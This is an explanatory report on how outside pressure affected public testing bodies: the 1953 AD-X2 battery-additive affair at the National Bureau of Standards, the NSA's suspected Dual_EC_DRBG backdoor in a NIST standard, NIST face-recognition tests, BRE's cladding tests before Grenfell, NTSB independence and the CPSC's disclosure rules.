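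Thye cancelled the Senate committee's hearings in April, saying they might confuse matters while scientists investigated, then abruptly revived them, according to Physics Today's *The AD-X2 Case* (1953). They ran from 22 to 26 June, and most of the witnesses favoured AD-X2. But Harold Weber, who had led the MIT tests, refused to endorse the product and told the senators that Laidler's interpretation was Laidler's own. The committee ended without a finding on the Bureau's conduct.

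### The date of Astin's reinstatement

Weeks announced Astin's permanent return on Friday 21 August 1953. A second article called "The Astin Case", in the October 1953 issue of Physics Today, gives that date and counts 144 days from the forced resignation, which matches Astin's letter of 30 March. Some accounts are off by a day, probably because newspapers carried the story on 22 August and the department's printed statement has that date.

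On 21 August Weeks announced that he would keep Astin. The National Academy of Sciences committee on battery additives, under the retired General Electric executive Zay Jeffries, did not report until 30 October, so its finding that the evidence supported the Bureau cannot have persuaded Weeks. APS News nevertheless puts the full reinstatement in the autumn, after the report, and Martin and Distillations give the same order. The postmaster general had cancelled the suspended fraud order on 20 August, so Ritchie and Astin each got what they most needed within two days, though no source describes a bargain.

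Astin technically never left, because the April reprieve came before his resignation took effect. However, NIST says he could not act officially as director in the meantime.

### What changed Weeks's mind

Weeks came under several kinds of pressure at once, so nobody can measure how much each contributed to his decision. The best documented came from Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences. On 31 March Weeks had promised the Senate that he would get the "best brains" to examine the Bureau and bring in independent scientists to test AD-X2 again. He then asked the academy for a committee on the battery work, but Bronk refused unless Astin stayed, at least temporarily. Weeks therefore needed help from people who objected to Astin's dismissal to provide the outside review he had promised.

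Bronk also belonged to the Visiting Committee, the five outsiders who reported on the Bureau's work each year. They had a legal right to advise the secretary but could not veto a dismissal. Martin found that the committee members had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the crisis to replace him with someone they preferred. As the dispute grew, they came to treat him as a symbol. When Weeks later asked them to suggest candidates for the job, they unanimously urged him to keep Astin.

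The 400 threatened resignations, which Distillations puts at more than a tenth of the laboratory's workforce, frightened the government because so many of the staff worked on weapons. On 13 April W. S. Hinman, the associate director for ordnance, warned that unless the matter was resolved "fairly and openly", industry would hire his staff away and leave the weapons divisions useless within a year. He added that disruption in just one area would set back the national guided missile programme.

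Newspapers had often portrayed Ritchie as a small businessman fighting a bureaucracy, but after the dismissal most of them portrayed Astin as the victim. Their criticism made it harder for Weeks to stand by his decision, but it was the review that gave him a way to retreat. In Congress, Senators John Sparkman and Wallace Bennett criticised the dismissal, although the small business committee had helped to bring it about. Distillations reports that Eisenhower ordered Weeks to back down. NIST's much more detailed history mentions no such order, so the claim needs better evidence.

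Of these defences, only the Visiting Committee and the academy had a standing role in advising the government on science. The existing scientific societies had to work out how to protest as they went along. Martin (2025), in *Science under Fire*, counts more than 12 organisations that publicly condemned the dismissal. The staff's threats, Bronk's condition and the two special committees were improvised within weeks. Astin's lack of rancour also helped. Even Thye, who still doubted the tests, told Astin he would like to have him as a friend.

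### What the Bureau lost

Weeks transferred control of the Bureau from Sheaffer to James Worthy, an assistant secretary who had opposed the dismissal. Sheaffer then resigned on 15 September 1953. Weeks became a strong supporter of the Bureau, but according to APS News, he never officially accepted that it had been right about AD-X2.

The Bureau also lost some control over its publications. In April 1953 the department tightened its ban on the battery reports and began requiring advance approval for several series of new publications. According to the cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, only the Department of Commerce could release the report to the public. As far as NIST could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on the battery publications.

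The FTC charged Ritchie with false advertising in 1954 and held 103 hearing sessions, at which his lawyers harshly cross-examined the Bureau's scientists. The examiner decided that users' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed the complaint in May 1956. Ritchie lost a later FTC case, in 1960, after he advertised that the government had tested and approved AD-X2. He also sued the government for $2.4 million, but asked for the suit to be dismissed after he saw the government's defence.

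The broader changes came from the committee that Weeks had set up to study the Bureau's functions, led by Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report of 15 October 1953 praised the Bureau's mission and called the decline of its basic programmes since 1950 "tragic". It recommended that the secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on commercial product tests. NIST interprets this as a way to keep the Bureau out of politics, since the secretary would answer for policy and the scientists for measurements. The division also gave a politician a recognised role in deciding how such testing worked. The Bureau eventually gave up commercial product testing.

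Kelly's committee also recommended moving the Bureau's outsized weapons work to the Defense Department. On 27 September, before the written report appeared, the government transferred four divisions with about 2,000 staff to the Army and Navy. The employees stayed at the same sites, but their employer and budget changed. The Bureau thus lost the people whose threatened departure had most alarmed the government.

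AD-X2 caused the dismissal, the ban on the battery reports and the Jeffries review, but it contributed less directly to the transfer. Some change was probably coming anyway, because the imbalance between weapons and basic research was years old and Weeks had announced plans to reorganise his department when he removed Astin. NIST traces the transfer to Kelly's recommendation rather than to an earlier plan. It calls AD-X2 a catalyst and accepts that the changes might have happened without it.

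### The heroic account and the historians

NIST's description of its short film about the affair, *The AD-X2 Controversy*, presents an agency defending scientific integrity and "a public servant standing up to do what is right". Much of that is fair, because Astin did not change a result to save his job, and the outside scientists who examined the battery work supported it.

NIST's official history argues that science may have lost in the legal arena, where officials gave uncontrolled testimonials as much weight as experiments. It also suggests that the regulators may have reached the right result, because customers were buying good instructions along with the powder. Its conclusion that the Bureau followed its policy throughout is too generous, since it also describes how Condon broke that policy by letting the National Better Business Bureau name AD-X2.

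Writers also disagree about Ritchie's honesty. Distillations finds it hard not to conclude that he was committing fraud, because AD-X2 had the same ingredients as Protecto-Charge, a powder he had already found useless. But according to NIST, Protecto-Charge was an earlier name for AD-X2, and the useless powder was an earlier product. NIST thinks Ritchie probably believed the Bureau would find merit in his powder. The postmaster general found too little proof that Ritchie intended to deceive.

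Martin's reading fits the evidence best. He calls the outcome a political and institutional victory that scientists won by organising rather than by convincing the government about batteries. The dates support him even more strongly than his own account does, since Weeks kept Astin before the academy had reported on the tests. Martin also credits the affair with helping to secure seven decades of considerable autonomy for federal science, which is harder to establish. Congress passed no law in response, and the director's legal position did not change. A later secretary who wanted to remove a director would mainly have had to consider how much trouble Weeks had brought on himself.

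## How did outside pressure affect the Bureau's computing work?

Between 1951 and 1954 the Bureau's computing programme lost the director who backed it, the mathematician who built it and its research institute in Los Angeles. Nobody overruled a measurement or suppressed a report. The AD-X2 dispute explains only part of these losses, because the programme also depended on military money and operated during the loyalty investigations of the McCarthy years.

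### Buying computers for other agencies

The Bureau came to computing as an adviser to government purchasers, much as it had to testing cement and light bulbs. In 1945 J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the main designers of the wartime computer ENIAC, suggested to the Census Bureau that an electronic machine could help with the 1950 census. The Commerce Department asked the Bureau for technical advice. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *John H. Curtiss*, a biography of the Bureau's chief of applied mathematics, the parties agreed in April 1946 that the Census Bureau would fund the computer and the Bureau would choose and buy it.

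The Bureau first paid Eckert and Mauchly for a design study. According to the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I*, the study took about a year instead of the planned six months and produced the specifications for UNIVAC, the first commercial computer. The Air Force and the Army Map Service then ordered one each. The Bureau's mathematicians judged whether the design suited the intended work, and its electronics engineers judged the components. Early in 1947 the Bureau also used Navy money to order a computer for itself from Raytheon. In both cases it had only plans and promises to evaluate, because there was no finished machine to test.

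By 1948 all these computers were late, and the Bureau was advising the buyers, supervising the suppliers and about to build a computer of its own. Neither the Computer Society's biography nor NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* mentions a complaint from a manufacturer, though one would have been unsurprising. Both draw on people who worked on the Bureau's computers, so they may have left complaints out.

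The manufacturers also had less to complain about than Ritchie did. The Bureau advised the purchasing agencies, so rivals had no published evaluation to quote. The government kept its UNIVAC orders and received the three machines in 1951 and 1952. Raytheon never completed the Bureau's computer, but it delivered a related one to a Navy missile centre in 1952.

### Sponsors take over the machines

The delays led the Bureau to build its own computers. George Dantzig, a mathematician who needed the Air Force's UNIVAC for economic planning problems, urged the Air Force to pay the Bureau to build an interim machine. That machine, SEAC, began useful work in May 1950, a year before the first UNIVAC delivery. NIST calls it the first fully operational American computer to store its program in its own memory, where the machine could modify the instructions as it ran. In Los Angeles, Harry Huskey built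 a second computer, SWAC, for an Air Force command that had not found a supplier.

The agencies that paid for this work strongly influenced how the Bureau used its machines. In 1951 John Todd, who ran the Bureau's Computation Laboratory, described SEAC on a visit to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos decided it needed SEAC for weapons calculations and took it over with its own crew, which left the Bureau even less time for development. Todd's group pleaded to have SEAC moved to their building so that they could at least use spare minutes, but were refused on the grounds that the delicate machine might not survive the move. Curtiss finally persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to put up a cinder-block building next to SEAC. The Bureau did move the machine a few years later, and it kept working until 1964.

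NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* reports that the military provided 80 percent of the Bureau's budget in the 1952 financial year. NIST's *The Crucial Decade* records that the research, operations and testing staff fell from 1,728 to 1,400 between 1949 and 1952 as funds for basic work declined. Representative Prince Preston complained that his subcommittee lacked control over an agency that could get more money from other agencies than Congress appropriated for it. Outside money therefore gave the Bureau some protection from Congress but made it dependent on the military.

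A 1950 revision of the Bureau's founding Act listed inventing devices for the government's special needs as one of the Bureau's functions, and this included computers. The revision also assigned all of the Bureau's functions to the secretary of commerce. NIST found no hostility behind this change, which brought the Act into line with a reorganisation of the whole department. But the secretary therefore already had legal authority over the Bureau's work when Weeks took office in 1953.

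### The attacks on Edward Condon

Edward Condon, the director who had asked Curtiss to survey the government's computing needs, was a theoretical physicist who had worked on radar and the atomic bomb. In late 1945 and early 1946 he also advised the Senate committee drafting a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. The military opposed the law.

In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its report relied on his contacts with eastern European diplomats and his ties to a society that promoted scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. It also quoted an FBI letter about his contact with an alleged spy, but left out a sentence saying that no evidence linked the contact to espionage. *The Washington Post* printed the missing sentence within days.

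In 1948, unlike in 1953, the secretary of commerce protected the Bureau's director, Condon, from Congress. Hours after the report appeared, the Commerce Department announced that it had cleared him six days earlier. Secretary Averell Harriman refused to give the committee the FBI letter. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared Condon that July. *Mathematicians Confront Political Tests* describes how the American Mathematical Society joined other professional bodies in protesting.

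That protection did not end the attacks. Condon asked several times for a hearing, but the committee postponed the one scheduled for April 1948 and did not hold it until September 1952, a year after he had left. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department became stricter with his staff. Lauriston Taylor, who handled the Bureau's security arrangements with the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled having to dismiss three people, two of whom held the commission's clearance but could not satisfy the department. A patent attorney who had reportedly said during the war that the Russians were "putting up a good fight" lost his job even though a hearing had cleared him.

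Taylor was recalling events from almost forty years earlier, but a court record confirms that such cases occurred. According to Judge Whitaker, officials suspended a Bureau physicist without pay in August 1951 over "reasonable doubt as to his loyalty". A review board reversed the finding eight months later. Taylor also remembered job candidates losing interest as soon as the conversation turned to security.

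Condon resigned on 8 August 1951, saying he could no longer afford a government salary. Two days earlier he had drafted a memorandum to President Truman about how the loyalty programme was harming scientific recruitment, though he almost certainly never sent it. Taylor recalled him asking how much longer he could drag the Bureau through the fight. NIST concludes that the committee's attacks were a major factor in his decision, which seems right.

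Schooley's *Allen V. Astin* attributes the attacks on Condon to his opposition to building up nuclear weapons, while the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *NBS Chief Called Before House Un-American Activities Committee* points to his support for civilian control and for international scientific organisations. Condon himself blamed the dispute over civilian control. His explanation has the best support, because Representative Chet Holifield had reached the same conclusion in July 1947, before the subcommittee's report. None of these explanations involves the Bureau's testing or computing work, but the computing programme lost its most important supporter because of the attacks.

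### How the Bureau lost the Institute for Numerical Analysis

The Institute for Numerical Analysis opened in 1948 on the campus of the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), with support from the Office of Naval Research. Numerical analysis is the study of methods for computing usable answers to mathematical problems, including problems that nobody can solve exactly. Few mathematicians took much interest in it before computers arrived. In the oral history *John Todd* (1996), Todd recalled that the Bureau's mathematicians disliked regular hours and formal dress and wanted to be as far from Washington as possible.

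The Bureau gave up running the institute in June 1954. NIST's *INA Pioneers the Field of Numerical Analysis* describes the closure as part of the aftermath of AD-X2, when the Bureau had to give up defence research. It gives as a second reason the secretary of defense's decision to stop letting outside agencies run university projects that his department wholly or largely funded.

The funding rule is a better explanation than the AD-X2 settlement. It fitted the institute exactly, because a civilian agency was running a project at a university with Navy money. The Kelly committee wanted to move only the weapons work, not the rest of the Bureau's military research. The institute did mathematics, so it could have stayed under the committee's reasoning.

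The dates also suggest that the committee's written report did not cause the transfer. On 21 September 1953, Leibler, a mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was already planning for the transfer. In *Suggested letter from General Canine to Admiral Nimitz*, Leibler (1953) considered how the institute's move to the university would affect a project called SCAMP. He wrote six days before the weapons divisions left the Bureau and more than three weeks before the committee's written report. But the committee had given Weeks its initial findings in July, so it could still have influenced the decision. The battery affair may also have left the Bureau too weak to ask for an exception, though no source describes it asking for one.

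Leibler's concern shows that the institute had another user with its own priorities. NSA's *Notes on a Proposed Research Project and Symposium* (March 1952), a planning paper, proposed a summer meeting under the institute's programme where mathematicians, most of them already chosen, would have a "private" place to discuss problems that interested an unnamed sponsor. The sponsor was probably the NSA's predecessor, since the paper comes from the NSA's files. The institute was a convenient host for secret work even though it was supposed to advance an open field of research.

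UCLA took over SWAC and ran it until 1967, but many of the institute's researchers left. George Forsythe became the founding head of Stanford's computer science department, and Todd and his wife, the mathematician Olga Taussky, later moved to the California Institute of Technology. Research in numerical analysis continued elsewhere, but the Bureau had lost its main centre for it.

### Why John Curtiss left

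Curtiss had recruited most of these mathematicians. He joined the Bureau in 1946 and wrote the plan for its mathematics division, which kept much the same structure for 25 years. He left in mid-1953, a few months after Weeks forced Astin to resign and about a year before the Bureau gave up the institute.

The reason Curtiss left is uncertain. The IEEE Computer Society biography, which draws on an obituary by Todd, gives none. Its speculation about what would have happened "had Curtiss been able to stay" suggests that the choice was not entirely his. But the biography also mentions that he found civil service rules inconvenient, and he spent a semester at Harvard in 1952. He could have left because of a loyalty investigation, the turmoil over Astin, the prospect of losing the institute or frustration, all of which fit the timing.

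According to the biography, the mathematics would have kept pace with the engineering if Curtiss had stayed and the institute had kept its support. That is a friend's judgment, and nobody can test it. But losing Condon, Curtiss and the institute within three years must have made it harder for the Bureau to set its own direction in computing.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: trusting an expert partner

The NSA had a much more direct influence on the Bureau's successor, NIST, half a century later. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

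Encryption depends on secret keys that an attacker cannot guess. Computers usually make these keys by using a formula to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. The formula relies on a secret internal number, called its state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream and may be able to work out the keys made from it.

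Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself repeatedly, using a rule for adding points on the curve. This is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is believed to be practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplied Q by its state and released most of the digits of the result. It then multiplied P by the same state to get its next state.

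The weakness was that the two points, P and Q, might have a hidden relationship. Someone who knows a number *d* for which P equals *d* times Q can collect one block of output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. One of them gives the full point, the state times Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives the state times P, and therefore the generator's next state. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from then on.

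Whoever chose the points could easily have created them with a known *d*, which nobody else could calculate. The NSA supplied the points, and the standard did not explain where they came from. Testing the generator's output could not show whether it had such a backdoor, because the output would look the same either way. The usual safeguard is to derive the points by a public procedure that gives the designer no choice over them.

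Insiders noticed the problem early. In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, replied that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST released the exchange only after the scandal.

Outside cryptographers first found a different fault in early 2006, when Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that the output differed measurably from random numbers. NIST published the standard anyway. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly how somebody who knew *d* could predict the output, though they did not accuse anyone of planting a backdoor. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator, which was also far slower than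 the alternatives.

NIST kept the generator in the standard for another six years. An appendix allowed users to create their own points, but products had to use the supplied ones to receive federal validation. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had boasted of becoming the sole editor of this one. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft revision. Nobody has publicly produced *d*, so the backdoor remains unproved, but the leaked documents and the NSA's refusal to explain the points make it the most likely explanation.

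NIST had never made its own finding about where the points in Dual_EC_DRBG came from, so the NSA had no finding to overrule. NIST had accepted these crucial numbers from the NSA, which had more expertise and an interest in reading encrypted messages. In the AD-X2 dispute, Astin could defend the Bureau's position with experiments by his own staff.

### What the 2014 review told NIST to change

NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to review how the agency developed cryptographic standards. This committee was the successor to the one that had urged Weeks to keep Astin. It appointed a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the computer scientist Edward Felten, and reported in July 2014.

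The review recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and work more closely with outside researchers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. It also called for a more open process, with clear records of who had contributed to a standard and how NIST had dealt with objections. It favoured public competitions for some new standards. NIST had already chosen the widely used encryption standard AES through such a competition, in which cryptographers around the world tried to break one another's proposals.

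The committee did not tell NIST to stop working with the NSA. Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA, which employed experts whom NIST could not easily replace. A public record of Kelsey's question and the answer he received would have alerted other cryptographers to the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG years earlier. But NIST did not act on the 2007 demonstration even though it was public, so publishing objections helps only if somebody at NIST has the expertise and authority to act on them.

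## What happened to other testing bodies whose results were unwelcome?

Other testing bodies have handled the naming of companies, funding, political control and the right of reply differently from the Bureau. NIST names the companies whose face recognition software it tests. The Building Research Establishment in Britain has depended on manufacturers' fees. US statutes separate the National Transportation Safety Board from the department it often criticises, and require the Consumer Product Safety Commission to hear from a company before publishing information that identifies it.

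### Face recognition: named developers who chose to take part

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a set of numbers, compares two sets and scores how alike the faces are. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats any pair that scores above it as the same person. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative fails to match two photographs of one person. Developers can submit their software to NIST, which measures these errors by running it on photographs from government files.

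In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how these errors vary between groups of people. NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, visa and immigration application photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and in some cases by more than 100. With a hundredfold difference, software that wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 in one group would wrongly match one in 1,000 in another. False negative rates mostly differed by less than a factor of 3.

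On the application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms developed in China produced few false positives on East Asian faces. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Grother and colleagues warned that a false match in passport checks or surveillance could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

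The study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts that gave results for every algorithm. No developer could complain of being singled out, because NIST had run the same tests on the algorithms of all 99 developers, which is much easier to do with software than with paint on brick walls.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group for companies that sell security technology, responded in February 2020 without disputing the measurements. It said that the study confirmed face recognition worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported, and that other people had drawn misleading conclusions from the study (Security Industry Association, 2020).

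The study gave the industry some grounds for saying so. Grother and colleagues pointed out that two widely cited papers on racial bias had tested software that guesses a person's sex, not software that recognises people. They also found that a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives. But the trade group's summary gave little idea of how large the differences were in most of the software. Both sides had reason to quote the study, and a developer with good scores had reason to defend it, whereas Jess Ritchie could sell AD-X2 only by discrediting the Bureau. No attempt to block the study or punish its authors has come to light.

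Companies that expected to dislike their results could simply not submit an algorithm. Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google submitted nothing, so the study contains no results for them. Amazon was then selling its Rekognition service to police forces, whose use of it was already controversial. The company said that NIST's test did not suit a cloud service, which may have been true, but NIST had no power to insist on another arrangement. Developers who took part could also choose what to send. Grother and colleagues described the algorithms as prototypes that were not necessarily on sale, and advised anyone running a face recognition system to test the version they used.

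NIST split the programme in 2023 into one part for face recognition and another for other face analysis, such as estimating age. The study by Grother and colleagues was still on NIST's website in 2026, on a page updated on 7 May, so NIST had evidently not withdrawn the findings. This is weak evidence about the programme's current staff or budget.

### Grenfell: a laboratory that manufacturers paid

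The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a British government laboratory until 1997, when the government privatised it. It continued to test building products for fire safety, and manufacturers paid for many of the tests because they needed the results to sell their products. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread over the outside of the building through cladding panels made of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

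In 2001, 16 years before the Grenfell Tower fire, BRE carried out large-scale fire tests of cladding systems for the department responsible for building regulations. One system used aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later installed on the tower, and it burned violently. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. It also found that by 2016 the department was well aware of the danger from such panels and had failed to act.

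The department had commissioned BRE's 2001 tests and, like the Bureau's clients, could leave the results unpublished, so nobody needed to pressure BRE to withhold them. The finding was inconvenient because the government would have had to rewrite its guidance and perhaps ask what cladding was already on people's homes. Architects and landlords choosing cladding had the most use for the results but no right to see them.

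The Inquiry also severely criticised BRE's work for manufacturers. In a passage quoted by Inside Housing, it said BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests". BRE staff had advised two insulation makers, Kingspan and Celotex, on how to meet the criteria for a safe system, although BRE also judged whether they had met them.

In 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) tested a wall system that included Celotex insulation. The system also contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, placed where they would help it pass, and BRE's report did not mention them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. Celotex used the pass to market the insulation for tall buildings, and builders installed it on Grenfell Tower. Kingspan, another insulation manufacturer, relied for years on a 2005 test even though it had changed its insulation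 in 2006. A buyer reading that report would have thought it covered the product on sale.

Apps reports in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* that BRE's witnesses were asked whether they had aimed to use a test to BRE's commercial advantage. This kind of influence differs from anything in the AD-X2 affair, where Weeks had to remove a director publicly to get his way. A laboratory that wants repeat business from a manufacturer has a reason to be helpful before there is an unwelcome result, and the manufacturer may never need to complain. The Bureau had little of this incentive because its fees went to the Treasury.

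The Inquiry found that much of BRE's work on the fire safety of external walls had suffered from poor practice and a lack of scientific rigour since 1991, six years before privatisation. The Construction Index blames commercialisation since 1997 for BRE's decline, but the sale cannot have caused faults that already existed. It probably made them harder to correct.

The Inquiry's findings about another organisation, the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which issues certificates for building products, are better evidence for the effect of fees. According to Inside Housing, the Inquiry criticised the BBA's "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers instead of insisting on high standards". The two organisations had different histories but went wrong in much the same way while manufacturers were paying them. However, a public client was responsible for the worst single failure to use a test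 result, in 2001.

### The safety board that Congress moved out of its department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and states their probable cause, but has no power to regulate. Congress created the board in 1966 and made it independent in its decisions, but placed it inside the new Department of Transportation, which would handle its personnel, budget and office services. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and regulates airlines, so the board had to investigate accidents that another part of its own department might have helped to cause.

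This arrangement led to trouble within four years. In October 1970 the head of the FAA and his deputy asked the board to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974). They were unhappy with an unreleased report that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 mid-air collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. Its chairman, John Reed, did not tell Congress about the request, although he promised the committee in 1971 that he would report any interference. He explained in 1973 that he had not thought the matter serious.

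Meanwhile, the White House wanted its own man in the board's top staff post. According to the committee, officials drove out the executive director, a career civil servant, and gave a former aide to a Republican senator nearly the same job under a new title. The former aide, who had no experience in aviation safety, told the staff that the White House had sent him to "straighten the Board out". He tried unsuccessfully to change how the board defined probable cause. The board also hired a political friend of the administration as a consultant at $100 a day.

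In March 1973 an assistant secretary of transportation told Reed that the administration might discipline Republican members over the board's annual report. The members wanted the report to repeat an earlier statement that the board's place in the department made people doubt its independence. Reed passed the warning on. He later wrote that the official had called back and told him to ignore the remark about discipline.

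In their letters to the committee, the members disagreed about how far the warning went. Reed wrote that it concerned only the board's place within the department. William Haley, one of the Republicans, recalled Reed telling him that the board should also avoid criticising the FAA in public. Isabel Burgess wrote that Reed had not used the word "discipline" when he telephoned her. Several members insisted that nobody had tried to influence the accident reports themselves. The committee's account was more alarming, but Democrats controlled the Senate and had political reasons to dwell on the Nixon administration's behaviour. Still, the members' letters confirm that a threat was made, and Reed never denied the FAA's request.

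Congress responded with U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975), which took the board out of the department from 1 April 1975. The law declared that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. It protected the board in several practical ways:

- The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than three of the five members could belong to one party.
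- Whenever the board sent a budget request to the president, it had to send a copy to Congress, and no agency could demand to approve its testimony first.
- Investigators could enter accident sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas, which a court could enforce.
- The board had to make its accident reports public, and the secretary of transportation had 90 days to answer each of its recommendations in writing.

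The subpoena power gives the board a large advantage over NIST in its dealings with face recognition companies. A court can order an airline to hand over maintenance records it would rather withhold. The board still has to persuade others to act on its findings, and it has done so fairly well. By August 2024, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients had carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations the board had closed.

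#### Letting manufacturers help without letting them conclude

The people who understand a modern airliner best usually work for its manufacturer, so the board could not investigate one using only its own staff. Under its party system, the manufacturer, the airline and others with useful knowledge join the investigation as "parties" and help to establish the facts. They may send the board their proposed conclusions, but the board alone analyses the evidence and decides on the probable cause.

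This limits a manufacturer's influence over the conclusions, but the manufacturer still has access to the evidence. Salon (1999) describes an investigation of a Boeing 737 in which parts of the rudder system disappeared for months while Boeing and United Airlines were examining them. The parts turned up at a United building in San Francisco, and the board accepted that their disappearance was an honest mistake. Boeing and United then found rudder problems on another 737 during routine maintenance and ran their own tests before informing the board, which publicly criticised them.

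Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, defended the party system but asked the research organisation RAND to examine it. Salon reported that he did so under political pressure. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) recommended strengthening the system, not abolishing it. Its summary describes the system as involving manufacturers "in the determination of the probable cause", which is looser than the board's own rule. The distinction between finding facts and drawing conclusions is useful but imperfect, because whoever helps to decide which parts to examine can affect the conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) still had sections on interested parties lobbying board officials and on using impartial outside experts.

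#### Removals in 2025 and 2026

The statute kept the board independent of the department for half a century, but the president still appointed its members. In May 2025 the White House removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term ran until 2026, and gave no reason, according to Carrier Management (2025). In March 2026 it dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican whose term ran to the end of 2027. A spokesman accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all this and called his dismissal a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). Neither dismissal has a known connection to an accident finding. President Trump was also dismissing members of other independent agencies to make room for his own appointees.

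On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The 6–3 decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The case did not concern the NTSB, but the FTC's law listed the same three grounds for removal as the NTSB's: inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the ruling lets the president remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

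A lawyer for the board could reply that the board makes no rules and prosecutes nobody, so it exercises much less executive power than the commission. Even if a court accepted this argument, a dismissed member would spend months or years in litigation while the board worked without them.

Vacancies can also stop the board from functioning. Its vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced in August 2026 that he would retire on 2 October, about three months after the Senate had confirmed him for another term. The announcement gave no reason for the timing. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, notes that his departure would leave three members, the minimum the board needs to operate, unless a new one arrived first. If one of those three also left, the board could not adopt any report.

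### Section 6(b): the company comments before release

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, created under a 1972 law, collects reports of injuries from household products and can seek recalls. Section 6(b) of that law requires the commission, as far as practicable, to notify a manufacturer and let it comment before publishing information that would let the public readily identify the company. The commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that releasing it is fair in the circumstances and that the release serves the law's purposes.

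In 2008, Congress cut the notice a company gets before publication from 30 days to 15, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2014). If the company objects and the commission decides to publish anyway, it must warn the company again, and the company can ask a court to stop the release. The commission can shorten the notice if it formally finds that public health and safety require it.

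Consumer groups say that the procedure takes far longer than the statutory periods. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) told the commission that the process between the commission and manufacturers often takes many years. Consumer Reports has written of delays of "weeks, months, or even years" and wants Congress to repeal the section. Both organisations campaign for faster disclosure, so their descriptions are not neutral estimates. A 15-day notice alone cannot account for a delay of years, and most of the time is presumably spent checking objections, negotiating wording and avoiding a lawsuit.

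A mistake in 2019 showed the kind of information section 6(b) can keep from the public. That April, the commission accidentally sent Consumer Reports accident data that still named the companies. The data linked infant deaths to the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper made by Fisher-Price. Consumer Reports published its findings, and Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that month. Parents had been using the product for nearly ten years. The quick recall suggests that naming the product made a difference, though it does not prove that section 6(b) alone had kept the information from parents.

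The section's defenders make a serious argument that a warning about a safe product protects nobody and can do lasting damage to its maker. Many of the commission's investigations find no hazard, according to a document published by the law firm Mintz (2020). Companies that expect such warnings may also stop telling the commission about possible defects, and it relies on them for much of its information. A right to comment would also have addressed Ritchie's complaint that the Bureau had condemned AD-X2 without testing it.

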